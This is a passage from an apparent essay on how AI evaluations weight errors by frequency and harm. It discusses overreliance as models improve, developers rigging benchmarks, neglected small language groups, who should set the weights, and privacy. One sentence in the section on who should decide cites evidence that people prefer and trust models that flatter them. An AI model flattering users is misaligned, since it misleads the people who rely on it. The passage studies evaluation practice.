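Reliance may change because the system improves. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), when a classifier was more accurate overall, people moved further from the truth and towards its wrong labels. Collins, in *Human-AI collaboration*, describes an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with a better AI spent less time on each résumé and followed its recommendations blindly, while those with a worse AI stayed more alert.

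A lower error rate doesn't always mean less harm. In the three-use example, model A gets 6% of code requests wrong and users act on half of those errors, so they act on 30 errors per 1,000 requests. Suppose a new version halves the error rate to 3%, and users trust it enough to stop checking. They now act on all 30 errors per 1,000 requests, the same number as before. If they also send 50% more code requests, the harm from code rises by half.

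This effect is limited because r can't exceed 1. Users already act on 60% of the dose errors, so halving the dose error rate would reduce the harm per query even if everyone stopped checking. The risk is greatest where users currently catch most mistakes.

Cutting back on checks can be perfectly sensible. Lijo models a worker who has to decide how long to check an AI's draft. In the main example, an error takes an average of 5 minutes to find if there is one and 10 minutes to fix, while a missed error costs 600 minutes later. The best amount of checking leaves errors in 5 ÷ (600 − 10), or about 0.85%, of the finished work, unless the AI is already more accurate than that. For several error rates, the formula gives:

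| AI's error rate | Worker's belief | Minutes of checking | Share of errors missed | Finished work with an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 12.3 | 8% | 0.85% |
| 2% | 2% | 4.3 | 42% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 0 | 100% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 1% | 0.8 | 85% | 8.5% |

When the AI's error rate falls from 10% to 2%, the finished work gets no better, but the worker saves eight minutes per task. Expected harm would stay the same, although the worker is better off. The last row shows real overreliance, where a worker who overestimates the AI's accuracy tenfold works faster but lets through ten times as many errors.

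The exact figures depend on Lijo's assumption about how quickly people find errors, and real workers rarely know an AI's error rate. Lijo tested the idea only on an AI reviewer. When told that the error rate was a tenth of its true value, the reviewer left a wrong figure in 22.5% of the drafts, compared with none when told the true rate.

Other factors may also make it hard for people to keep checking. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) notes that human inspectors miss a disproportionate share of rare targets, and Ibrahim and colleagues argue that a more capable model's mistakes will be more convincing. Paying people to stay vigilant gets more expensive as errors become rarer, according to research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon described in Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*.

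Publishing a score can itself affect how much people rely on a system. *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018) reports that people judging whether reviews were fake followed a machine's predictions more often when they saw any statement of its accuracy, even one of 50%, which is no better than chance. Explaining the 50% in terms of frequencies removed almost all of the effect. Experience with a system can also reduce reliance. *How Accurate Does It Feel?* (2023) cites research in which people stopped trusting an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it performed better than they did.

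Evaluators should therefore treat r as specific to a model, its users and the time of measurement, and measure it again after a major release. Until they have new data, they can cautiously assume that r is 1.

Developers should also look at where a new model makes its mistakes. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) argues that users learn when they can trust a system, so an update should respect what they have learned. A new version might be more accurate overall but worse at converting units. If users had stopped checking conversions, the new errors would fall where r was highest.

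### Choosing the weights to win

A company that chooses the weights after seeing the results can often choose the winner. The maker of model A could truthfully advertise its lower frequency-weighted error rate, and the maker of model B its lower expected harm.

Leaving out unfavourable tests is just as effective at making a method look good. *A Simple Way to Deal with Cherry-picking* (2018) compared two standard prediction methods on 66 datasets. One was better on average, but reporting only the five most favourable datasets could make the other look better. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018) made a worthless idea look good by picking 20 datasets from a public collection. It warns that outsiders usually can't tell whether a researcher chose the datasets before or after seeing the results.

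Publishing the weights before running the test is the obvious remedy, but it also lets developers see which questions are worth training on. If model A's developer obtained the test's dose questions and trained on them until the model made no errors, its measured harm would fall from 1,542 to 342 units per 10,000 requests, well below model B's 840. Real users might see no improvement. A frequency-weighted score has the same weakness, except that the developer would train on the writing questions.

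Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, calculated how many of a leaderboard's tasks a developer would have to train on to move a given model into first place. On a set of 24 reasoning tasks with 4,507 models, the median was 13 tasks when the leaderboard averaged the scores and 22 when it used the mean win rate, the average share of rival models that a model beats on each task.

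That makes the mean win rate attractive for a general leaderboard but poorly suited to measuring harm. It ignores the size of each gap, so beating a rival's dose error rate by 6 percentage points earns no more credit than beating it by 0.1. Evaluators who care about harm would do better to keep the weighted average and use fresh questions each time. Replaying recent conversations helps because a developer can't train a model on conversations that haven't happened yet.

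### People the weights leave out

Weighting by volume gives heavy users more influence unless the evaluator counts people rather than requests, and it gives small groups very little either way. Suppose 0.1% of requests are in one language, and a chatbot gets 30% of them wrong, compared with 4% of other requests. The extra errors add only 0.026 percentage points to the overall error rate. Weighting by stakes doesn't solve this, because expected harm is severity multiplied by frequency.

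This could affect many languages. *ABAQUS* gives 2,403 of its 4,559 active languages a score above 0 but below 10, and 96.7% of those stay below 10 when the weights change at random. Different groups may also need different models. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) found much clearer preferences between models when it ranked them separately by language and task than when it grouped the comparisons at random.

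People who stop using a system disappear from its logs. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (2018) models this by assuming that users are more likely to leave when a system fails them more often. Suppose 90% of users get wrong answers 5% of the time, the other 10% get them 30% of the time, and each group loses a share of its members equal to its error rate in each period. If nobody new joins, the smaller group shrinks from 10% to about 2.4% of users after five periods. The average error rate falls from 7.5% to 5.6%, although the system hasn't improved for anyone.

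A developer who followed that average would have less and less reason to help the people who were leaving. Reporting the error rate for the worst-served group avoids this if the group is large enough to measure. Usage logs can't show what people who have left or never joined would use the system for, so an evaluator needs to survey them.

### Who should decide

Developers set most weights now, often just by choosing the questions. They know more than anyone else about how often each kind of use occurs, and they can adjust the weights quickly when use changes. But they also gain from weights that favour their own models, so they shouldn't be the only ones setting the weights.

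Users know their own circumstances and have the best claim to decide about risks that fall only on them. But their ratings are a poor substitute for weights. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites evidence that people prefer and trust models that flatter them. Users may also undervalue harm to others. Someone who asks for a quick fix to a company's payment system may not be the one who loses money if the fix fails.

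Experts can judge which mistakes are serious in their own field. Bankers did this for *BankerToolBench*, which scores its criteria at 1, 3, 5 or 10. They have no such expertise in comparing mistakes across fields. A pharmacist can rank two dosing errors and a programmer can rank two security holes, but neither has special knowledge of how many security holes are as bad as one overdose, because that depends on values as well as facts.

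Regulators have the best claim to making these comparisons when the harm falls on the public, because they answer to the public at least indirectly. They can also require companies to disclose data. But they are likely to be slower than developers to notice a change in use, and companies will lobby them. Regulators can avoid some of the hardest comparisons by setting a separate limit for each dangerous use, such as a maximum error rate for questions about drug doses. A good score for writing then can't compensate for bad medical advice, though someone still has to choose each limit.

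It is probably best to divide the work. Developers would report frequencies, independent researchers would measure reliance, and experts would grade errors within their fields. A public body would set the ratios between fields after hearing from users, including those whom the system serves badly. Each score should come with results for other reasonable weights, so that people who disagree with the official weights can see whether different ones would change the result.

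### Privacy and outside access

Good weights require a lot of information about users. The reliance measures that Ibrahim and colleagues propose would draw on people's conversations, drafts and later behaviour. To find out whether someone took a wrong dose, a company would have to track what that person did after the chat, including in some of the most private parts of their life.

Collecting less data may not be enough. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) said they adjusted their checking to the stakes, the time available and their confidence in the AI. The study found no single behaviour that reliably showed whether they were overseeing the AI well. A researcher who recorded everything to compensate would have a detailed record of how each person works.

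For sensitive subjects, a paid panel of people who know they are being studied seems much better than secretly tracking all users. The researchers can also delete the raw recordings afterwards. People who agree to take part may be less private or more careful than others, which could bias r. That risk seems acceptable, especially when even a large error in r wouldn't change which model is chosen.

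Outsiders can run such panels and ask experts to grade the harm. Frequencies are harder for them to check, because companies rarely share their logs, and public collections such as WildChat go out of date. A company could fill much of this gap without releasing any conversations by regularly publishing counts of requests by subject, language and product type, and letting an independent auditor check them.

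Privacy rules can make these counts less useful for the people who most need attention. If a company hides every category with fewer than 1,000 users, it hides small language groups and rare, dangerous uses. An auditor with confidential access could examine those categories and publish only whether the system performs much worse on them.
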